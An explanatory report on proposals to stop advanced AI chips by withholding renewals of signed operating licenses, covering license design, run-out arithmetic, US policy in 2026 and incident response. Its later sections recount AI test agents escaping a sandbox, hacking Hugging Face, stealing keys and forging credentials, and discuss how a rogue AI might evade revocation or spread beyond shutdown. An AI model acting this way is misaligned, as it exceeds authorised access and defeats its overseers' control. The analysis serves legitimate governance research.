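# Refusing to Renew AI Chip Licenses as an Emergency Pause or a Sanction

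## What does it mean to stop renewing AI chip licenses?

Some researchers propose that the chips behind advanced AI should work only while they hold an operating license, a digitally signed file that lets one chip run for a set time or a set amount of computation. The issuer, the body that signs the licenses, could then stop a chip by not renewing its license. In mass non-renewal, the issuer would withhold new licenses from all the chips of a company, a country or the world, and those chips would stop as their current licenses ran out. This is only a proposal, and the papers that work out the engineering include just a sentence or two about it because they focus mainly on stolen and smuggled chips.

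### The chips and what they do

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales, tracks six designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States, and Huawei and Cambricon in China. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Companies in this supply chain would have to build a licensing requirement into the chip's circuits or the software its manufacturer signs, so a handful of governments could in principle impose one on nearly every new chip.

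Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's figures, estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Targeting either company by refusing renewals would require singling out the chips it rents in other companies' data centers.

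AI chips are used for both training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by running large quantities of data through it, often on many chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chip can do either, and the simplest kind of operating license doesn't distinguish between them, so refusing to renew it stops a company from running its models for customers as well as from training new ones.

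### How a license works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the fullest account of a license for chips already on the market. Petrie proposed that updating the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, might be enough to add licensing without new circuits. His license is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a license number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits. The issuer signs the file with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.

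When the chip starts, it first confirms that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then searches its memory for a license and makes four checks:

1. The license must name this chip.
2. The license number must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
3. The allowance must be a sensible figure, not a negative one for example.
4. The signature must match both the file and the issuer's public key.

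If the license is valid, the chip records in protected memory that the number has been used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computation until it receives a valid one.

Most of these checks prevent an obvious fraud. The chip's identity in the file stops an owner from using one license on thousands of chips, and the number stops him from reusing it on the same chip forever. A forged license would fail the signature check. To replace the issuer's public key with his own, an owner would have to alter the firmware, which would then fail the manufacturer's check at start-up. He also can't reinstall an older version without licensing if the chip has rollback protection, a counter that only increases and blocks earlier versions. The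 scheme depends on the issuer's and the manufacturer's private keys staying secret, and the theft of either would defeat it. Petrie also concedes that firmware alone does not stop someone who physically attacks the hardware, though he expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

How long does a license last? Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At an assumed clock speed of 1.75 gigahertz, or 1.75 billion cycles a second, that comes to

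10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.75 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 571,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days.

The answer moves with the clock. A setting of 1,980 megahertz, which Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, give in an example for an Nvidia chip, would bring it down to about 5.8 days. Switching the chip off does not save the balance, because in Petrie's design a partly used license is lost at power-down. (Whole licenses are another matter: an owner may be able to store unused ones.)

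A week is only an example. Petrie leaves the length to the issuer, who has to weigh the burden of frequent renewals against the ability to halt chips in an emergency. The hardware may also limit the choice. One secure way to record used licenses is to burn a fuse in the chip for each one, and Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. Licenses of 6.6 days would use about 276 fuses in five years, so some chips might need longer licenses to avoid running out.

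### Why silence is enough

An ordinary off switch needs a signal. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably deliver one to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and with no internet connection. An owner could keep the chip running by unplugging the network cable. Petrie therefore builds on the dead man's switch, the kind of control that stops a train when the driver lets go of it. The chip stops unless it keeps receiving licenses, so an owner who cuts the connection also cuts off the licenses the chip needs to run.

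This later design works on the same principle as Petrie's 2024 design but is harder to break, because it moves the check from firmware into the circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip each control a simple operation the chip needs. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a license signed for that number, so old licenses can't be reused. Its allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is powered on. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100, and that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding logic.

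Licensed chips do not need a permanent network connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a chip can verify its license offline and receive the next one whenever a network link or a physical delivery is available. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that the owner of a data center deliberately kept off the internet could email the regulator a list of chip identities.

The drawback is that when a license fails to arrive at a data center, its operator cannot tell from that alone whether the issuer refused it, the network failed or the signing key was lost. Petrie's 2025 paper counts the destruction of every copy of the keys as an attack in its own right, since it would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping backups in several places. Against network failures, it recommends licenses that last for days, which leaves time to restore the link or carry the files by hand. The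 issuer therefore has to keep signing licenses even in normal times. If all 20.2 million chips needed a license like the one in Petrie's example, it would have to sign about three million a day just to keep them running.

### Four refusals that are easy to confuse

The word "license" causes much of the confusion. An export license is a government's permission to ship goods abroad, and O'Gara and colleagues note that it is unrelated to the digital license a chip reads. Refusing an export license stops a delivery, but chips that have already arrived keep working. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a model it released in May 2024 on Nvidia chips stockpiled before the American export controls of October 2022, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Conditions written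 into an export license do not solve this problem by themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds the requirements attached to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China difficult to audit and enforce.

Revocation means cancelling an operating license before it has run out. This requires a message to reach the chip, and the chip's owner can block that message by unplugging the network cable. The literature uses the term loosely. Petrie's 2024 paper says regulators could "revoke chip usage" "simply by not re-issuing new licenses", which is non-renewal. The difference matters in an emergency because a chip whose license isn't renewed keeps working until it uses up its remaining allowance.

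The designers mainly had in mind non-renewal for individual chips. If an inspector finds that chips are missing from a data center, the regulator stops renewing their licenses, and within days or weeks the chips are useless to whoever has them. The regulator bases this decision on evidence about those particular chips, so owners who have kept theirs in place are unaffected.

Mass non-renewal uses the same mechanism as refusing to renew a single chip's license. The issuer does not sign a new license, and the chip cannot detect whether millions of others have also been refused. The cryptography makes refusing many licenses no harder than refusing one, and if anything it is less work. But the reasons must be different. Mass non-renewal responds to a danger in the world or the conduct of a government, and most of the owners who lose the use of their chips will have broken no rule.

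### From smuggled chips to an emergency brake

The idea grew out of the October 2022 export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls within the US Commerce Department, asked for technical mechanisms that could support them, and two reports published in January 2024 explored the options. One was *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It proposed "operating licenses", keys that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, much as a company renews a software license. A key would lapse if, say, the chip's owner had acquired it in breach of export rules. The report also suggested tying an early version to the terms of an export license, which would link the two kinds of license in practice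 but keep them legally separate. It listed enforcing international AI agreements as a later application.

In the other report, from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described what they called offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, break it into three parts: the license, a meter, and a "throttling action" that takes effect when the license is spent. The meter could measure clock cycles, energy, data sent to memory or multiplications performed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's version the chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance, which for a large training run is much the same as stopping. The RAND report also described a separate idea that involves no renewal, the "Fixed Set", which would restrict the size of a cluster by limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed.

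Petrie's 2024 design, which built on both reports, also suggests a wider use for licensing. He explains how a regulator could stop licensing missing chips, then adds that regulators could delay new licenses "more broadly" if a frontier AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. A measure against chip theft could then halt an industry, though he does not say how broadly or for how long licenses would be delayed, or who would decide.

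Later writers have proposed three uses for non-renewal. In a dangerous incident, the issuer would stop renewing licenses so that a harmful AI system, or the people misusing it, ran out of working chips. If states agreed to pause training of models above a stated size, non-renewal would enforce the agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" that would work even on hardware already in place. As a sanction, the issuer would withhold licenses from one state's chips until that state changed its conduct. Ansari discusses withholding the signal from chips diverted to an unauthorised country, and says the main objection is the leverage this would give whoever controls the signal, an objection many states will find decisive.

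The technology is still some way from ready for these plans. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six, since Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. CNAS estimated that developing properly hardened chips would take 18 months to four years. In April 2026 Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Intel On Demand, a related commercial product, sells customers licenses to unlock functions of a processor they already own. But CNAS warns that commercial security features of this sort are not typically built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and a government facing mass non-renewal would be such an attacker.

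There is similarly little political support. Of eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include offline licensing in firmware and four include kill switches. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates and periodic location checks among the examples. Disabling a chip that a location check finds in the wrong place would require a separate mechanism.

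## How quickly and how completely would the chips stop?

After a mass non-renewal order, a covered chip keeps working until it has used up every license its owner holds for it. The delay depends on how long a license lasts, when the current ones run out and how many reserve licenses the owner has stored. Chips that never needed an operating license would keep working.

### Running down a fleet of 100,000 chips

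Suppose a company has 100,000 chips on 90-day licenses, with expiry dates spread evenly. When the issuer stops renewing, the licenses have between one and 90 days left, so about 1,111 chips (100,000 ÷ 90) stop each day. Half the chips are off by day 45, and the last one stops on day 90.

Because the number of working chips falls in a straight line, the work the fleet can still do is the area of a triangle:

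½ × 100,000 chips × 90 days = 4.5 million chip-days.

The whole fleet would do that much in 45 days, so the company could still do a good deal of computing after the order. A job that needed another 40 days of the full fleet would finish on day 60 instead of day 40, if the company could spread it over whatever chips were still working.

Reserve licenses let the fleet keep working much longer. Petrie's 2024 design lets a chip hold several licenses, so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt its owner's work. If every chip has one license in reserve, no chip stops before day 90. The fleet then shrinks by 1,111 chips a day until the last one stops on day 180. In total, the fleet does 135 full-fleet days of work, three times as much as it could without the reserves. If each license lasts L days and each chip has r reserves, the fleet has L × (r + ½) full-fleet days of work left and the last chip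 stops after L × (r + 1) days.

The issuer could instead give every license the same expiry date, say the first day of each quarter. Without reserves, the average wait is still 45 days, but the actual wait ranges from 0 to 90 days, depending on when the order comes. An order given just before renewal day stops the whole fleet almost at once, while one given just after leaves all 100,000 chips working for three months. A government planning a sanction could time its order to come just before renewal day, but a government responding to an accident could not. A common date also makes ordinary failures worse. If the issuer's systems broke down on renewal day, every chip would stop, whereas with staggered dates only 1,111 chips would stop for each day of the breakdown.

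These averages treat all the fleet's work as equally important, but the operator will not. It knows when each license runs out, so it can move its most valuable work to the chips whose licenses last longest. In the staggered fleet, 10,000 chips have more than 81 days left, so a job that needs 10,000 chips can run at full speed until day 81, when nine-tenths of the fleet is already off. With one reserve license per chip, it can run until day 171. A job that needs half the fleet can run for 45 days, or 135 with the reserves.

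Moving work to the chips whose licenses expire last has practical limits. Those chips may be in different buildings, and a large training run needs fast connections between its chips. Inference is easier to move, since almost any working chip with the model loaded can answer a customer's question. But an operator that expected a refusal could time its renewals so that one whole cluster always had the newest licenses. To prevent this, the issuer could set the expiry dates itself and mix them within each cluster. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then lose about 111 a day, however the operator rearranged its work.

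The figures above also assume that the chips run continuously at a steady speed, because Petrie's licenses count clock cycles rather than days. An owner could postpone some of the work by switching off a chip that still had a reserve license, then starting it again a year later and getting the full 90 days from that license. Power failures would shorten the run-out, because a partly used license doesn't survive a loss of power. A blackout at a data center after the order would permanently stop every chip there that had no reserve license.

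### Limiting reserves and shortening licenses

Petrie proposes to prevent stockpiling by making owners prove they have used their old licenses before they receive new ones. As proof, the chip would sign an attestation with its own private key, and anyone with the manufacturer's list of matching public keys could check the signature. An owner who was saving licenses could not provide this proof, so the issuer would send no more.

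How long the chips keep running depends on what the issuer accepts as proof that a license has been used. In Petrie's design, the chip records a license's number when it starts using that license, not when it finishes. If the issuer accepted this record as proof, it could send each chip its next license on the first day of the current one. The fleet would then always hold about one reserve license per chip, which brings back the 135 days. The issuer would do better to ask for the meter reading as well. If it sent a new license only when a chip had seven days left, the chips would stop between 7 and 97 days after the order, or 52 days on average. The seven-day margin protects owners against late deliveries but also adds seven days to the run-out.

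Restarts make it hard to keep reserves this low. A chip that restarts on the tenth day of a 90-day license loses the other 80 days and needs a new license at once. Without a reserve, it sits idle until the issuer replies. Operators would therefore have a legitimate reason to request spares, and the issuer could not easily tell a cautious operator from one preparing for a cut-off. Petrie describes an alternative for chips that lack secure memory for recording used licenses. At each start-up, the chip generates a new request containing random data, and the issuer signs a reply to it. This would leave owners little to stockpile, but no chip could restart without a reply from the issuer.

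Shorter licenses are the most direct way to stop chips faster. The table compares four license lengths for the same fleet, assuming staggered expiry dates and no reserves.

| License length | Work left after the order | Last chip stops | Chips stopped by a three-day failure at the issuer | Licenses per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 full-fleet days | Day 90 | 3,333 | 20 |
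| 30 days | 15 full-fleet days | Day 30 | 10,000 | 61 |
| 7 days | 3.5 full-fleet days | Day 7 | 42,857 | 261 |
| 1 day | Half a full-fleet day | Day 1 | 100,000 | 1,826 |

Shorter licenses would burden owners who have done nothing wrong. A three-day failure at the issuer would stop about 3% of the fleet under 90-day licenses and 43% under weekly ones. If a data center is kept off the internet, its staff would have to bring in new files every week under weekly licenses, or every day under daily ones. The chips' limited supply of spare fuses may also rule out the shortest licenses. Petrie guesses that a chip could probably record the 20 licenses it would need in its lifetime on a 90-day schedule and might manage the 261 for a weekly one, but not the 1,826 for a daily one. Each restart would use up one more of the licenses a chip can record.

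The issuer could use long licenses in quiet times and switch to short ones when it became worried, but the chips would first have to use up the long licenses they already had. In the example, the change would take up to 90 days to reach the whole fleet, so the issuer would have to see the danger coming about three months ahead.

### Chips that would keep working

This arithmetic applies only to chips with a licensing mechanism. A chip sold without one will work until it wears out unless someone adds one, which for chips already in use means a firmware update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install the update. Failing that, governments could make it a condition of favourable treatment in future export license decisions, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would work on a large cloud company that buys new chips every year,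 but they would do little to persuade the owner of a smuggled chip, who has no warranty to lose and no export license to apply for.

Even if an owner willingly installs the new version, the update must also raise the chip's rollback counter, and Petrie would have the chip attest that the counter has gone up. He also warns that if the manufacturer releases firmware with a security hole, an owner who stops updating at that version can exploit the hole indefinitely. The manufacturer can fix later versions, but it can't force the fix onto a chip whose owner refuses it.

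Chips from makers outside the scheme are a larger gap. An American licensing law could reach Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, but Huawei and Cambricon would take part only if China agreed. The Institute for Security and Technology found in February 2026 that the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China did not appear to be changing China's push to build its own AI hardware and software. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026.

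The better export controls keep covered chips out of China, the fewer chips there an American issuer could later stop by refusing to renew their licenses. Petrie hoped instead that chips with a licensing mechanism might be safe enough to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. It is doubtful that these customers would want them, since Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its chips.

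Physical tampering is the remaining gap. Someone with physical access might interfere with the meter or the part of the chip that halts it, and Petrie says this is difficult to prevent in general. He proposes having several meters check one another, packaging chips so that tampering leaves traces, and inspecting data centers without warning. These measures would make tampering slower and easier to detect, which may be enough in an emergency lasting weeks. They are less reassuring for a sanction lasting years, during which a government could improve its methods and spread the cost over many chips.

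How much of the world's computing power could a scheme cover? At present the figure is probably zero, since as recently as April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches as lacking a working prototype. Future coverage depends on who takes part, and three sets of assumptions give an idea of the range:

- If the five American companies that, by Epoch AI's count, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 updated all their chips and nobody else did, the scheme would cover that 71%. A law in one country might achieve this.
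- If the owners of half the remaining computing power also took part, coverage would rise to about 85%. The other 15% would include Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and the chips of owners who refused.
- If nobody updated existing chips, coverage would grow only as new chips came into use. Suppose that the world's total doubled every year, and that participating makers supplied nine-tenths of the new computing power. The scheme would cover 45% after one year and about 68% after two.

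The yearly doubling, the nine-tenths and the half are illustrative guesses. The 71% is an upper limit for its case, because some older chips may lack the security features the update needs.

Partial coverage changes the end of the run-out more than its beginning. If only 71% of the example fleet had the mechanism, the fleet would fall to 29,000 working chips by day 90. It would do 58 full-fleet days of work in those 90 days instead of 45, then continue at 29% of its normal rate for as long as the order lasted. An operator that knew which chips lacked the mechanism would move its most important work to them.

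World averages are also a poor guide to the effect on any one target. The easiest chips to cover belong to American cloud companies, and a state under American sanctions is likely to rely on other sources. If it used mainly Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and chips bought before the scheme began, non-renewal would have very little effect on it. It might be more exposed through chips that its companies rent in other countries, but to stop those, the issuer would need to know who was renting them.

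### What the United States requires in late 2026

The main American measures of late 2026 deal with where chips are, who may buy them and who may rent them, and none would make a chip stop for lack of an operating license. Requiring operating licenses would be premature in any country until someone has shown that the mechanism works.

The Chip Security Act comes closest by requiring "chip security mechanisms". The original bill applied to the advanced chips and servers that already need American export licenses for many destinations. It also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes three main provisions: the Commerce Department would set up location verification, manufacturers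 would report possible diversion, and the department would study further safeguards against misuse and theft. Of these, only the study might later lead to operating licenses.

By early December 2026 the bill had not passed but was close to becoming law. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, approved it on December 3. This version would direct the Commerce Department to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Because of the word "or", a fairly modest system could be enough, perhaps one that counts an owner's chips without measuring where they are.

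Early forms of location checks already exist. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses "landmark servers" at known places. A server sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network congested. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

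CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, finds location verification feasible at a significant cost and recommends combining it with physical inspections. CSET expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would not reliably distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

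Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, cannot halt a chip because it has read-only access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence is a program installed on the owner's servers that reads operating data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). It works with the last three generations of Nvidia's data-center chips, and on the two newest it can also confirm by attestation that a chip is genuine.

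The tool covers a small share of chips so far. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. Nvidia has not announced a start date for the requirement or a penalty for ignoring it.

Nvidia's announcement came at the end of a month in which the American government had taken several steps against chip smuggling. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports, based on six unnamed sources, that President Trump authorised a crackdown on November 5 on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips this way, to its Entity List, along with six linked companies.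 *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Megaspeed now needs the department's approval to obtain American exports and is unlikely to get it. The listing does not affect the chips Megaspeed already has.

A Commerce Department rule released on November 16 goes further, since it can affect chips that are already installed. It requires an export license for chips going to any data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a foreign data center that later starts providing that much power to such a company needs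 authorisation for the chips it already has. The rule also requires export licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt from this requirement, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says they must report monthly.

Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license, the same period as in the example fleet. A data center that misses the deadline risks losing future shipments, according to The Vanguard USA, but its existing chips keep running. Under 90-day operating licenses with no reserves, those chips would all have stopped by the deadline.

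Officials can also take months to give an order, as they did before the crackdown. Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May and again in August, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his undersecretary resisted carrying it out. The blacklisting of Megaspeed came about six months after the first approval. If an order not to renew took as long, the example fleet could renew its 90-day licenses twice before the run-out began.

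## Could it contain a dangerous AI incident in time?

Mass non-renewal would have been too slow to stop the three-day attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attackers were AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing the agents and had not meant them to leave the test. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The report gives times to the minute, so it is possible to work out what an issuer would have known each day and which chips it could have named.

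### Three days in July

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but on July 8 the agents got out through a flaw in a service that stored software for them. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. They extracted the first internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11, were running commands there by that afternoon, and had copied private source code by early on July 13.

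Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. This took two days from detection, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. On July 16 the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which blamed an "autonomous AI agent system" and said the model was still unknown. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

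OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about odd activity inside its own network at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On July 20 they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

There is less independent evidence for the response than for the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of July 7 to 13. The account of what OpenAI did from July 19 onwards comes largely from OpenAI itself.

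### What an issuer would have known

| Date | What people knew | Chips an issuer could have named |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious scanning of its network to ExploitGym | Those running ExploitGym, if OpenAI had reported the scanning |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | None |
| July 16 | The public knew that AI agents had attacked, but not whose | None in particular |
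| July 19 | OpenAI knew that ExploitGym agents were misbehaving in its own network | Those running ExploitGym, if OpenAI had reported it |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face had matched their evidence | The same chips, after OpenAI had begun stopping the test |

Until July 19, an outside license issuer had no reason to single out OpenAI. The agents had sent part of the attack through a customer's program hosted by Modal, a cloud company, so an investigator tracing the connections back from Hugging Face could have reached Modal first. A program that only passes on commands doesn't need an AI chip. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that on July 30 Hugging Face was still correcting its account of who had set up the program.

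If the issuer had guessed right on the morning of July 11 and refused to renew the license of every chip OpenAI used, about 3% of the chips would have stopped within three days on 90-day licenses, or 43% on weekly ones, as in the example fleet without reserves. Either way, plenty would have been left to run a few agents. Daily licenses would have been fast enough, but the issuer would still have needed to know whose licenses to refuse. An order on July 20, when the evidence was good, would have stopped about 6% of chips on 90-day licenses by July 25, the day OpenAI halted all training and inference with the model mainly responsible.

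The better opportunity came on June 27. OpenAI's staff had already connected the scanning to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. An order that day would have stopped every chip on a weekly license by July 4, a week before the attack. But it is hard to imagine an issuer giving that order over an alert that the company's own staff thought harmless.

### Faster ways to stop a model

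OpenAI stopped the first runs five and a half hours after the July 19 alert, but in the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from its cloud systems. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, then found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29. A developer can act within hours, but only if it notices the problem, wants to stop and knows where its models are running.

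A cloud company can close an account without the developer's agreement. But it has to know which account to close, and it can't do anything about a developer that runs its own data center. In July, closing the account behind the outside program at Modal would have removed one route for the attack but left OpenAI's models running.

Cutting the power to a building stops every chip inside, including chips that never needed an operating license. It also stops everything else there, and the authorities would have to deal with backup generators. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives preliminary ratings of how ready different controls are. It rates controls applied at the data center "High", meaning that they face no technical hurdles, and controls built into chips "Low", meaning that no working prototype exists.

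Revocation would be quicker than non-renewal if the message reached the chip. It would reach a cooperative company's chips, but such a company can switch its own chips off. By July 19 the agents had administrator control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and agents with that control might be able to block a revocation message. Non-renewal would give them no message to block, but they might attack the key that signs licenses instead. On July 13 the agents stole a different key, the software-storage service's signing key, and used it to forge administrator credentials. A license key kept on a connected server would be exposed to the same kind of theft.

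Two days after OpenAI's announcement, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers would control the switch, which would act on the model, so the chips would not need to change. The government could order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown depending on the severity of the incident, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

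The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began inside a test, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, five times as long as the attack lasted. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

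As of November 26, 2026, the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress sat in January. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists two other House bills, one on standards for controlling AI agents and one called the AI Emergency Button Act. It also says that on September 16 the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same "emergency button" name. Some opposition is about who would control the switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy wants companies to control it and the government kept out.

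### If the AI has already spread

OpenAI's agents relied on models running on OpenAI's systems. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere would be much harder to stop. An appendix by Barnett and colleagues lists measures for this kind of emergency, starting with finding the hardware the AI is running on, perhaps from its internet address. They write that if the AI has reached only a few data centers, shutting those down is fairly straightforward, but if many copies are running on personal computers, tracking them down may be effectively impossible.

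The appendix also proposes using identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job sites to limit the spread, and adding fail-safes to stock markets and power grids so that one failure doesn't set off others. It mentions electromagnetic weapons, cyber weapons and shutting down parts of the electrical grid as last resorts for further research. Operating licenses would make little difference in the bad case, because personal computers would not need them.

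Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looks at three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone, quickly and worldwide:

- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions. The walls of a data center might protect the chips anyway, and another nuclear power could mistake the explosions for an attack.
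- **Shutting down the internet** might start with the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. American organisations run nine of the 12 sets. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names.
- **Releasing other AI programs** to hunt the rogue AI, or to use up the computing power it needs, is the most targeted option and the most speculative. The hunters might escape control as well.

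Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, and suggests that future work examine "alternative hardware-based options." Non-renewal would be one such option. It is far more attractive than a nuclear explosion because it destroys nothing and the issuer can reverse it by signing licenses again. But a rogue AI that noticed the refusals could copy itself to machines that don't need a license before the last one expired.

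### Where non-renewal could still help

Non-renewal is better suited to preventing a restart than to forcing the initial shutdown. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken over its software-storage service, and it took the service offline. It repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight UTC. If OpenAI had needed new licenses to resume, someone outside the company could have asked whether the repairs were good enough.

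Petrie's design makes this possible even with long licenses, because a chip loses its partly used license when it is switched off. If OpenAI had switched off the test chips on July 5, any without a reserve license would have stayed off until the issuer signed a new one. If a company refused to cooperate, the authorities could stop its chips quickly by cutting the power for a few minutes. Chips without reserve licenses would not work when the power came back, and refusing to renew their licenses would keep them stopped without keeping the power off for months.

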